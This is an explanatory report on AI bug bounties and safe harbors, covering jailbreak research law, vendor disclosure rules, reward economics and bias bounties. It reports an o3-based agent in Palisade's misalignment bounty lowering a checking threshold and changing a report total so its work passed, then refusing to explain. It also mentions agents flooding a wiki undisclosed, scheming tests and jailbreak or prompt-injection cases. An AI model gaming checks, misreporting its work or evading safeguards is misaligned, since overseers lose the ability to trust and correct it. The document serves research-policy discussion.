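### The Copyright Office says no, for a helpful reason

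Some researchers tried to remove one of the legal risks by asking for an exemption from section 1201 for research on AI "trustworthiness", including bias and harmful outputs. The U.S. Copyright Office refused in October 2024. The main reasons in its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) are that the research probably doesn't violate section 1201 and that the obstacles researchers described come from companies' control over their own online services.

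Section 1201 applies only if a technical measure controls access to a copyrighted work and someone circumvents that measure. The U.S. Copyright Office considered three possible examples:

- **Accounts.** A login system does control access. But a banned researcher who opens a new account and enters a valid password hasn't bypassed it, and most district courts have taken this view of valid passwords. Breaking into the login system would be different.
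- **Rate limits.** These restrict how often someone can send requests. A researcher who waits longer between requests is complying with the limit.
- **Safeguards.** A jailbreak prompt goes through the same filters as any other prompt and doesn't disable them. Because an almost endless variety of prompts can get through, the filters don't work like a lock that needs a key.

The Office also used the researchers' own evidence against them, quoting a 2024 paper in which Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that legal protection alone wouldn't prevent account suspensions.

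Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had supported an exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. Suzy Wilson, another Copyright Office official, told reporters that the decision was not a judgment on the research, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

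The researchers lost, but they can now cite the Office's reasoning if a company claims that a jailbreak violates section 1201. A court could still disagree, especially since the Office called parts of the evidence thin. The decision also doesn't protect researchers from claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or a company's terms of service.

### Why a safe harbor may not cover a jailbreak

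Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to "research and disclose vulnerabilities" under its bounty policy. The policy covers infrastructure and code, so protection is fairly clear for someone who finds the chat-history flaw, but not for someone who jailbreaks Claude or tests it for bias. Yet the same policy asks people to email Anthropic about jailbreaks. Anthropic is unlikely to sue someone for sending a report it requested, but the researcher has to rely on its goodwill.

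Anthropic also decides "in our sole determination" whether the researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues objected to similar wording at Anthropic and Meta because a company could use it to punish research that embarrassed it. They proposed two commitments instead. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith research on any behavior that the company's usage policy forbids, and the company would not be the only judge of good faith. A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts.

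Companies might worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. The legal promise is fairly safe from this, because it protects only people who can later show they followed the disclosure rules. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a researcher and someone planning to poison a person may type the same question, and the company has to decide whether to block the account before it knows which one is using it.

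Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. But many bounty hunters work alone and may have no institution to vouch for them. The alternative is an open appeals process, which helps anyone but may leave an account closed for weeks. Anthropic requires bounty hunters to register with a HackerOne email address and put their username in every request. It could use these identifiers to avoid banning bounty hunters by mistake, though it doesn't promise this in its policy.

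OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This was an improvement, although according to the paper it was still unclear which activities qualified. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also calls for protection from both lawsuits and suspensions, and notes that companies could promise this by contract without waiting for legislation.

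Many smaller companies offer researchers no legal protection. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI vendors and found a safe harbor clause in 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws, but in only 18% of the other 120. The remaining 96 vendors had no policy. In total, about 54 vendors, or one in five, had a clause. Even those clauses may not help with jailbreaks, since only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them.

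### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research on January 20, 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, waive some restrictions in its terms of service, and support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. The listed commitments don't mention account suspensions.

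HackerOne's older version, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, dates from 2022 and protects conventional security research. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the new version also covers tests of model behavior, unintended outputs and ways around safeguards. HackerOne cites *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 paper on flaw disclosure by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, among the recommendations behind it. It also advises companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, as Anthropic reserves the right to do.

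New HackerOne programs get the Gold Standard by default, but a company has to opt in to the AI version. Opting in doesn't change the program's scope, so a researcher may have legal protection for a jailbreak that earns nothing.

None of the four large developers appears to have adopted it. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement. Anthropic's old disclosure program had the Gold Standard, but HackerOne's records of May 7, 2026 don't show the AI version for that program, or either version for Anthropic's paid bounty. OpenAI runs its public bounties on Bugcrowd, while Google and Microsoft take reports through their own sites, so these three would probably have to write similar promises into their own rules.

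### What the four companies' rules say

The table compares the companies' main terms. OpenAI's publication rules come from SiliconANGLE's 2023 report, and its rules on other people's data come from BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, a less reliable secondary account. The third-party rule comes from OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*. Google's terms are from its general security program as of February 2025, and the terms of its AI program may differ.

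| | OpenAI, 2023 and 2026 | Google, February 2025 | Anthropic, May 2026 | Microsoft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal promise | Safe harbor, with some model research added by March 2024 | No safe harbor clause in these rules | No legal action if Anthropic decides the researcher acted in good faith | No legal action or report to police over accidental or good-faith violations |
| Other people's data | Stop, report it and delete all copies | Use only your own accounts | Report accidental access and keep no data | Stop, report it and delete the data |
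| Third-party services | Follow their terms when testing MCP connections | Google can't authorize tests of partners' sites | Covers only tests of Anthropic's systems | Microsoft can't authorize tests or prevent lawsuits |
| Publication | After OpenAI authorizes it, with a target of 90 days | After reasonable advance notice | After written confirmation, with no deadline | General description after the fix; exploit details 30 days later |

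Microsoft treats research under its rules as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. In separate testing rules, it encourages people to try to bypass a system prompt or an AI model's restrictions, as long as they work within their own accounts, but forbids them to extract training data or model weights. A researcher can therefore have permission to attempt a jailbreak that Microsoft's bounty won't pay for. Microsoft still reserves the right to respond to anything that looks malicious, "regardless of intent", and says that violations can lead to account suspension.

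Google advises researchers to create a separate account for testing, because it can't guarantee that it will restore an account its systems disable. This is sensible advice, but researchers still bear the risk of losing an account.

The rules on other people's data protect privacy but can make a leak harder to prove. If a chatbot shows a researcher a stranger's medical details, the researcher may have to delete the only copy, and the company may then fail to reproduce the leak. The safest approach is probably to report at once and ask the company to preserve its logs.

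Agents make the limit on third-party services more important. Radware's ShadowLeak test, for example, connected a ChatGPT agent to Gmail, and OpenAI can authorize an attack on its own agent but not on Gmail. Microsoft offers partial help when a report affects another company. It shares the technical content only after that company promises in writing not to sue, and shares the researcher's name only with the researcher's written permission.

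### Who decides when to publish?

Researchers often publish on a fixed date to pressure a slow vendor. Pwn2Own's organizers, for example, give vendors 90 days. But Microsoft cancels a researcher's eligibility for a bounty if they set a deadline for the fix. It may also demand repayment from someone who publishes early, and it forbids submitting the finding to a conference before the fix. Anthropic sets no date by which it must give permission to publish, so a researcher who follows its rules could wait indefinitely.

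Google usually withholds the reward if a researcher publishes a flaw without giving it reasonable notice, but it decides case by case. It also usually refuses to pay for flaws reported through a broker, so selling a finding to 0DIN first could rule out a reward from Google.

These restrictions give vendors time to protect users, but they work badly when a vendor wrongly rejects a report, because the researcher then has no fix to wait for. For example, OpenAI reopened PromptArmor's report about OpenAI's log viewer only after PromptArmor had published its findings. A reasonable rule would let researchers publish a rejected finding after a short notice period, since the vendor has already decided it needs no fix.

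The non-disclosure agreement in OpenAI's biology program restricts researchers more than an ordinary publication rule does. There is a strong case for keeping a working jailbreak secret if it could help someone make a biological weapon, particularly when the company can't fix it quickly. Publishing it would help attackers immediately, and most readers could do nothing to protect themselves.

The drawback is that outsiders have to trust OpenAI's account of its safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, criticized the nondisclosure requirement in OpenAI's first public bounty in 2023 as "shortsighted". She told TechTarget that the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements when payment isn't guaranteed, and that the public should know about risks a company chooses not to fix. OpenAI declined to comment on its disclosure practices.

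Her objection is stronger for ordinary software flaws than for biological jailbreaks, but even a biology program doesn't need complete secrecy. Anthropic published detailed results from its first safeguard bounty without releasing a method that attackers could copy. OpenAI could do the same, or let an independent reviewer who has signed the agreement confirm its results.

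## Do the rewards draw researchers to the most important risks?

Companies can draw skilled researchers to a target by paying more for it, as Google did when it raised its rewards in 2024. But bounties pay best for flaws that one person can find quickly and prove with a single demonstration. No standing program pays reliably for evidence that a model deceives people, treats some groups unfairly or slowly harms its users, and higher rewards alone probably wouldn't change that.

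### What would the most important work be?

A company might want researchers to prevent the most harm, protect the most users, or teach it the most about severe but rare dangers. These goals can require different research.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw exposing private chats would cost 10,000 people $100 each if a criminal exploited it, and that there is a 50% chance of this happening if nobody reports it. Reporting the flaw prevents $500,000 of expected harm. A jailbreak might help someone cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. Reporting the jailbreak prevents $10 million of expected harm if the chance of that disaster is one in 100,000, but only $100,000 if the chance is one in 10 million. The two reports are equally valuable at one in 2 million, and nobody can estimate such a small chance well enough to say which report matters more.

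If the goal is to protect the most users, a leak of customers' chats comes first, no matter how likely a disaster is. Companies have their own reasons to favor this goal, since customers whose chats leak can leave or sue.

If the goal is to learn, the answer depends on what the company already knows. The company learns little from a fifth leak of a familiar kind, even though fixing it protects people. It can learn more from a careful jailbreak attempt that fails, but bounty programs rarely pay for failed attempts.

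### What an hour of work pays

A researcher choosing between targets can compare their expected pay per hour:

chance of success × reward ÷ hours of work

The table uses invented figures for a product flaw and a universal jailbreak. The last row is based on about 1,950 hours of work a year, which is enough for 48 attempts to find a product flaw or 13 to find a jailbreak.

| | Product flaw | Universal jailbreak |
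|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 3% |
| Reward | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Hours of work | 40 | 150 |
| Expected pay per hour | $25 | $10 |
| Chance of earning nothing all year | Under 0.01% | 67% |

The jailbreak's reward is ten times the product flaw's, but the work pays less than half as much per hour on average. The hourly pay would be equal if the researcher had a 7.5% chance of success or if the company raised the prize to $125,000. Even then, someone who needs a steady income might prefer to look for the product flaw.

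The $5,000 in the example is generous, since OpenAI's security program paid about $590 per rewarded report in early 2026. With a 20% chance of earning $590, a researcher would have to finish each attempt in under five hours to make $25 an hour. Average payments this low encourage people to look for quick, minor flaws.

Duplicates reduce the pay further. The 2022 paper *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* reports that they make up 30% to 40% of submissions to bounty programs. If 35% of the researcher's valid reports are duplicates, the $25 falls to $16.25. If the company also wrongly rejects one in ten of the remaining reports, the pay falls to about $14.60.

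A prize that goes only to the first winner has a similar effect, which grows with the number of contestants. If *N* equally skilled people each have a chance *p* of finding a universal jailbreak, and each successful person is equally likely to finish first, one person's chance of winning the prize is:

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*) ÷ *N*

If only the first contestant to succeed is paid, expected pay for the jailbreak falls from $10 to $8.75 an hour with ten contestants who each have a 3% chance of success. The drop is small because two or more of them rarely succeed. With 100 contestants, expected pay falls to about $3.20 an hour. OpenAI originally paid only the first winner in its GPT-5.5 biology bounty.

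A company could also pay researchers for trying. In the example, a stipend of $2,250 plus the $50,000 prize would bring the jailbreak's expected pay to $25 an hour. On average, this would cost the company the same as a $125,000 prize, but the researcher would take much less risk. The company would have to choose participants carefully and check that they did the work.

### What happened when Google paid more

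The best evidence about pay comes from Google's general security program. In July 2024, Google raised the program's top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for the least important targets unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the flaws that researchers reported in the 18 months before the change with those they reported in the six months after it. All the authors are affiliated with Google, which gave them access to its internal ratings of each flaw.

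The elasticity in the table is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means the two grew at the same rate. The monthly numbers for the most important targets are calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Flaws reported to Google | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.2 |
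| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Exceptional reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Most important targets | About 0.3 | About 3.3 | 7.2 |

Google received reports of 37% more flaws, but its monthly payments nearly quadrupled, from about $53,000 to $202,000. Researchers mainly changed where they looked. Reports about the most important targets rose about tenfold, while the share about ordinary Google products fell by about half. Reports of severe flaws overall rose no more than reports of flaws in general, so the higher payments seem to have worked mostly by directing researchers to particular targets.

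The tenfold rise is uncertain because it is based on only about six flaws before the change and 20 after it. The 95% confidence interval for that elasticity runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Google's new price table also added a category for flaws with "global impact", so reviewers may have labeled some flaws differently after the change. Still, two Google programs that kept their old rewards showed no similar rise.

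Researchers already in the program found many of the additional valuable flaws. About as many newcomers joined each month as before, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these people had moved from other companies' programs, in which case part of Google's gain came at those companies' expense.

In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) found a similarly weak overall response to pay on HackerOne, where Ng worked. They analyzed more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020 and estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, meaning that doubling the reward would bring only about 10% to 20% more valid reports. Their data didn't include severity, so they couldn't have detected a shift like the one at Google toward more important flaws.

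### Newer programs, new people and other motives

Researchers also respond to how new a program is. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programs on HackerOne. The rate of discovery peaked within weeks of a launch and then declined in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. By this formula, the rate falls to about 40% of its earlier level when a program's age increases tenfold. Flaws found later earned higher rewards on average, but not enough to make up for being harder to find.

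Sridhar and Ng also found that older programs received fewer valid reports. The typical program got four a month, and a program older than three quarters of the others got 2.56 fewer a month than one older than only a quarter of them.

The evidence on whether new programs take reports from existing ones is mixed. Maillart and colleagues estimated that each program launched in a given month took between 1.2 and 2.3 reports from existing programs that month. Sridhar and Ng found no clear effect from new programs, but did find that programs received fewer reports as they aged. Sridhar's earlier thesis, also called *Hacking for Good*, found that new programs did take reports from existing ones, but that programs didn't clearly receive fewer reports as they aged. The results seem to depend on the choice of data and statistical model.

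Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new researchers over trying to keep successful ones, because each person tends to run out of ideas about one company's software. They estimate that a program with twice as many researchers finds about 2.1 times as many flaws. OpenAI's loyalty bonuses and GitHub's invitation-only rewards aim instead to keep successful researchers. The Google results partly support this approach, since veterans found many of the valuable flaws once those flaws paid well enough.

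*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) surveyed 159 bounty hunters, who ranked money as the top benefit, followed closely by learning and then enjoyment. They cared more about a program's scope than its rewards when choosing one. Their biggest complaints were slow responses and lower rewards than they expected. More than half spent ten hours a week or less on bounties, and most of those who reported their bounty income earned under $30,000 a year.

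### How much of this applies to AI?

The findings probably apply quite well to conventional flaws in AI products, since the same people can find them with the same skills. AI targets also seem to attract researchers because they are new. In 2025, one of the Google programs that had kept its old rewards received more exceptional reports, and most of the additional reports were about AI products that Google had just added to the program's scope.

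The findings apply less well to safeguard bounties. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which higher pay helped online workers if they believed that more effort would improve their results. A researcher looking for a missing permission check can reasonably believe this, but one who has spent 100 hours on a jailbreak without success may not.

AI tools could also change which work pays best. Wang and colleagues' main study stops at 2024, partly because such tools became popular in 2025. In the earlier example, if a tool cut the time for a product flaw from 40 hours to 10 but didn't help with jailbreaks, the product flaw would pay ten times as much per hour as the jailbreak. Duplicate reports would probably reduce that advantage as more people used the same tools.

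### What the standing programs don't pay for well

Deceptive and misaligned behavior is hard to reward through a bounty because people disagree about what counts as proof. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, ran a temporary bounty for such behavior in August and September 2025. It received 295 submissions and rewarded nine with prizes of $250 to $1,000, totaling $3,750 (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025, *Misalignment Bounty*).

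Each contestant supplied a task and a self-contained software environment. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in each environment. An AI judge flagged possible misbehavior, and people chose the winners. In one winning entry, the agent had to audit a company's transactions, but a checking program rejected its report for finding too few anomalies. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from 10,000 to 1,000 and changed the total in the report from zero to five. It later refused to explain how it had done the task.

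Palisade's contest shows that a bounty can collect clear examples of misbehavior cheaply. But contestants could keep revising a task until the agent misbehaved, so the winning entries don't show how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary use. Palisade also judged entries on "viral potential", which favors entries that make a good story over those that show a common problem.

Finding AI misbehavior can take a team even when it leaves public traces. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework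 for reporting such behavior. Its Safety Bug Bounty requires "plausible and material harm" for this kind of report, and posts on a little-used wiki might not qualify.

Public bounties come too late to catch problems that appear while only a company's staff can use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such failures in a model designed for long tasks. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed them, and the company paused access while it built new tests and monitoring.

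Detecting slow social harms requires a different kind of access. OpenAI has AI systems search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened, then check whether the model did something that might have caused it. An outside researcher can't do this without access to many people's private conversations. One sad conversation is little evidence that the model caused harm, because the user may have been upset about something else.

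Bias is similarly hard to prove. Suppose a model recommends 52% of men and 48% of equally qualified women for interviews. That could be a serious injustice if a large employer used the model, but no single answer would reveal it. By a standard calculation, a researcher would need to test about 2,400 résumés from each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What the bias bounties achieved

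Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, had identified only five programs that paid outsiders to find bias by November 2024. American organizations ran all five as temporary contests. Twitter was the only company to hold one on its own product, although the research firm Forrester had predicted that many large companies would do so in 2022.

Twitter's 2021 contest covered software that automatically cropped images. Users had complained that the software was racially biased, and Twitter had confirmed problems through its own study and partly stopped using it. Contestants had one week and access to the model and code. Prizes totaled $7,000, including $3,500 for the winner, and about 25 contestants earned nothing. The organizers said that entries revealed forms of bias beyond race and gender, and that some contestants weren't machine learning experts.

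The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI, studied the contest for its 2022 report on bounties for algorithmic harms. According to Kucenko and colleagues, the group saw potential in the idea but criticized the scoring. Entries got more points for harms that affected more people, which gave contestants less reason to investigate harms to small groups, such as transgender people. Twitter also paid nothing to the users who had first noticed the problem, and it didn't publish the winning entries' scores.

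The US Defense Department ran a bias bounty in early 2024 with a larger prize pool, $24,000. Anyone in the United States could enter, even without knowing how to code, and contestants tried to get biased answers from an open-source chatbot in situations relevant to the military. Keith Hoodlet won first place with findings that included discrimination against pregnant women and a tendency to assume that senior officers were men. The department told Nextgov that a second contest would "soon follow" (*Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*, 2024), but Kucenko and colleagues had found no sign of it by November 2024.

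These contests show that people can find biased behavior quickly, some of them without technical training. They are much weaker evidence that bounties lead to repairs, because Twitter's software was already partly out of use and the Defense Department was testing a chatbot that other people had made.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) proposes paying for repairs directly. A contestant identifies a group for which a model makes too many errors and submits a better model for that group. The payment is proportional to the size of the group multiplied by the improvement. Cutting the error rate by 20 percentage points for 1% of users earns the same as cutting it by one point for 20% of users, because both reduce the overall error rate by 0.2 points.

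This makes the total cost predictable. If a model starts with an error rate of 10% and the company pays $1,000 for each point of overall improvement, it can't owe more than $10,000. But the formula has the same weakness as Twitter's scoring, since researchers earn less for fixing errors that affect small groups. It also works only if there are correct answers to measure errors against, and these are hard to define for a chatbot giving career advice.

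### The argument over wider bounties

Supporters of wider programs want companies to pay for reports of a broader range of dangerous behavior. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* supports this and proposes larger prizes for the worst dangers, such as a model guiding a beginner through every step of making a weapon. It also proposes a practice environment where newcomers could qualify for private programs, and suggests that outside organizations pay for proof that a feared behavior is possible, such as a model copying itself in a controlled test.

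The best reply is that paying for examples of bad behavior encourages people to provoke it. Palisade's bounty had this problem, and a larger prize would give contestants more reason to keep revising their tasks. A program could reduce the problem by running each entry many times with slightly different wording and paying more if the behavior persisted, though this would make judging more expensive. The forum post also suggests that companies study whether their safety bounties help at all, which they should probably do before expanding them.

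OpenAI and Google have argued that individual rewards don't suit problems with a model's behavior, because fixing them requires long research or training. That is a good reason not to expect a quick fix, but a company can pay for information before it knows how to use it. OpenAI built new tests from the failures it saw in its long-running model, and examples from outsiders could help in the same way. Kucenko and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for bounties that would pay for valuable information even without an immediate fix.

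The vendors could answer that they already have more examples than they can study, though this is probably not true of serious failures that their own tests missed.

Other critics think bounties are cheap labor. Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens wrote the report *Bounty Everything* after more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts. *Bounty Everything* warns about "relying on vulnerable workers to fix vulnerable systems", according to an event page from SIWPS, a research institute at Columbia University. In the earlier example, a company gets 150 hours of work on a jailbreak for an average of $1,500. Hiring a tester for the same time at $100 an hour would cost $15,000.

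Sridhar and Ng found that researchers respond only weakly to pay. They see this as good news for small companies, which can get useful reports without offering much money. A critic could say the same result shows how easily companies can underpay people who want experience.

The best reply to the labor critics is that many bounty hunters work part-time, enjoy the work and learn from it. A company that replaced its bounty with a few salaried jobs would exclude most of them. But this reply is weaker for bounties on difficult safeguard work, where people may spend weeks on a problem and earn nothing.

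Some critics also see bounties as publicity. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, called Twitter's cropping software "relatively unimportant" and noted that its systems for choosing posts and targeting ads remained closed. He was probably right about the choice of target, but a company can reasonably start with a less important system, and Twitter let contestants publish their findings. Twitter never held another contest, which is stronger evidence that the bounty was for publicity.

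### Grants, hired testers and government evaluators

A company or government can also pay people to test products whether or not they find a flaw, by funding a research project with a grant or hiring testers for an agreed fee. Government evaluators can test products from several companies and don't need those companies' business.

No study appears to have compared all four methods directly. The ratings in the table are therefore judgments based on the evidence above.

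| Risk | Bounty | Grant | Hired testers | Government evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed accounts and data | Good, because one demonstration is enough | Useful for building testing tools | Good before release | Seldom worth the cost |
| Hijacked agents | Good for finding new attacks | Good for defenses that several companies need | Good for measuring success rates | Useful for comparing companies |
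| Help with weapons | Finds some jailbreaks | Limited by the need for secrecy | Good, because failed attempts also earn money | Good for judging how dangerous an answer is |
| Deception and misalignment | Collects examples | Good for developing new tests | Good if they can use unreleased models | Useful for checking a company's claims |
| Bias | Finds cases worth investigating | Good for large comparisons | Depends on who the company hires | Useful where discrimination is illegal |
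| Slow social harms | Poor | Good if the company shares data | Limited by short contracts | Good if the government can obtain data |
| Other flaws that need internal access | Poor | Depends on the company's cooperation | Good | Good if evaluators get access |

Hired testers are most useful when failed attacks are informative. A company that pays ten people to spend 150 hours each on a jailbreak can ask all of them to record what they tried. Under a bounty, those who fail have little reason to do so. However, a company may stop hiring testers who embarrass it.

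Research on deception by AI models already relies on specialists. According to a September 2025 announcement archived by Longterm Wiki, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research designed tests for scheming, in which a model hides its aims, and found signs of it in several companies' models under controlled conditions. Designing those tests was a research project, but a bounty would have paid only for the result.

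Grants can also pay for tools that many people use, such as a good public test for biased hiring advice that could be run on every new model. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the market for undisclosed flaws, built by researchers from MIT and Harvard. In the model, rewarding better tools and techniques reduced attackers' supply of flaws more efficiently than paying for the flaws one at a time. This finding is fairly credible coming from HackerOne, which earns its money from bounties.

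Paying for one kind of work can draw researchers away from another. In December 2024, Google gave a large grant to a small group of its best bounty hunters, and Wang and colleagues report that this drew their attention away from the normal program. A company that wants more research on misalignment may have to accept fewer reports of ordinary flaws, at least until more people learn to do both.

For bias and social harms, publicity can work even if the researcher isn't paid. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that companies improved their face analysis software after a public audit named them and published how the software's performance differed between groups. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) warns that badly designed rewards could weaken the motivation of people who already look for such problems. Researchers who work this way need permission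 to test and publish more than they need a prize. According to Smith (2022), the Algorithmic Justice League's report recommended both legal protection and some guaranteed form of public disclosure.
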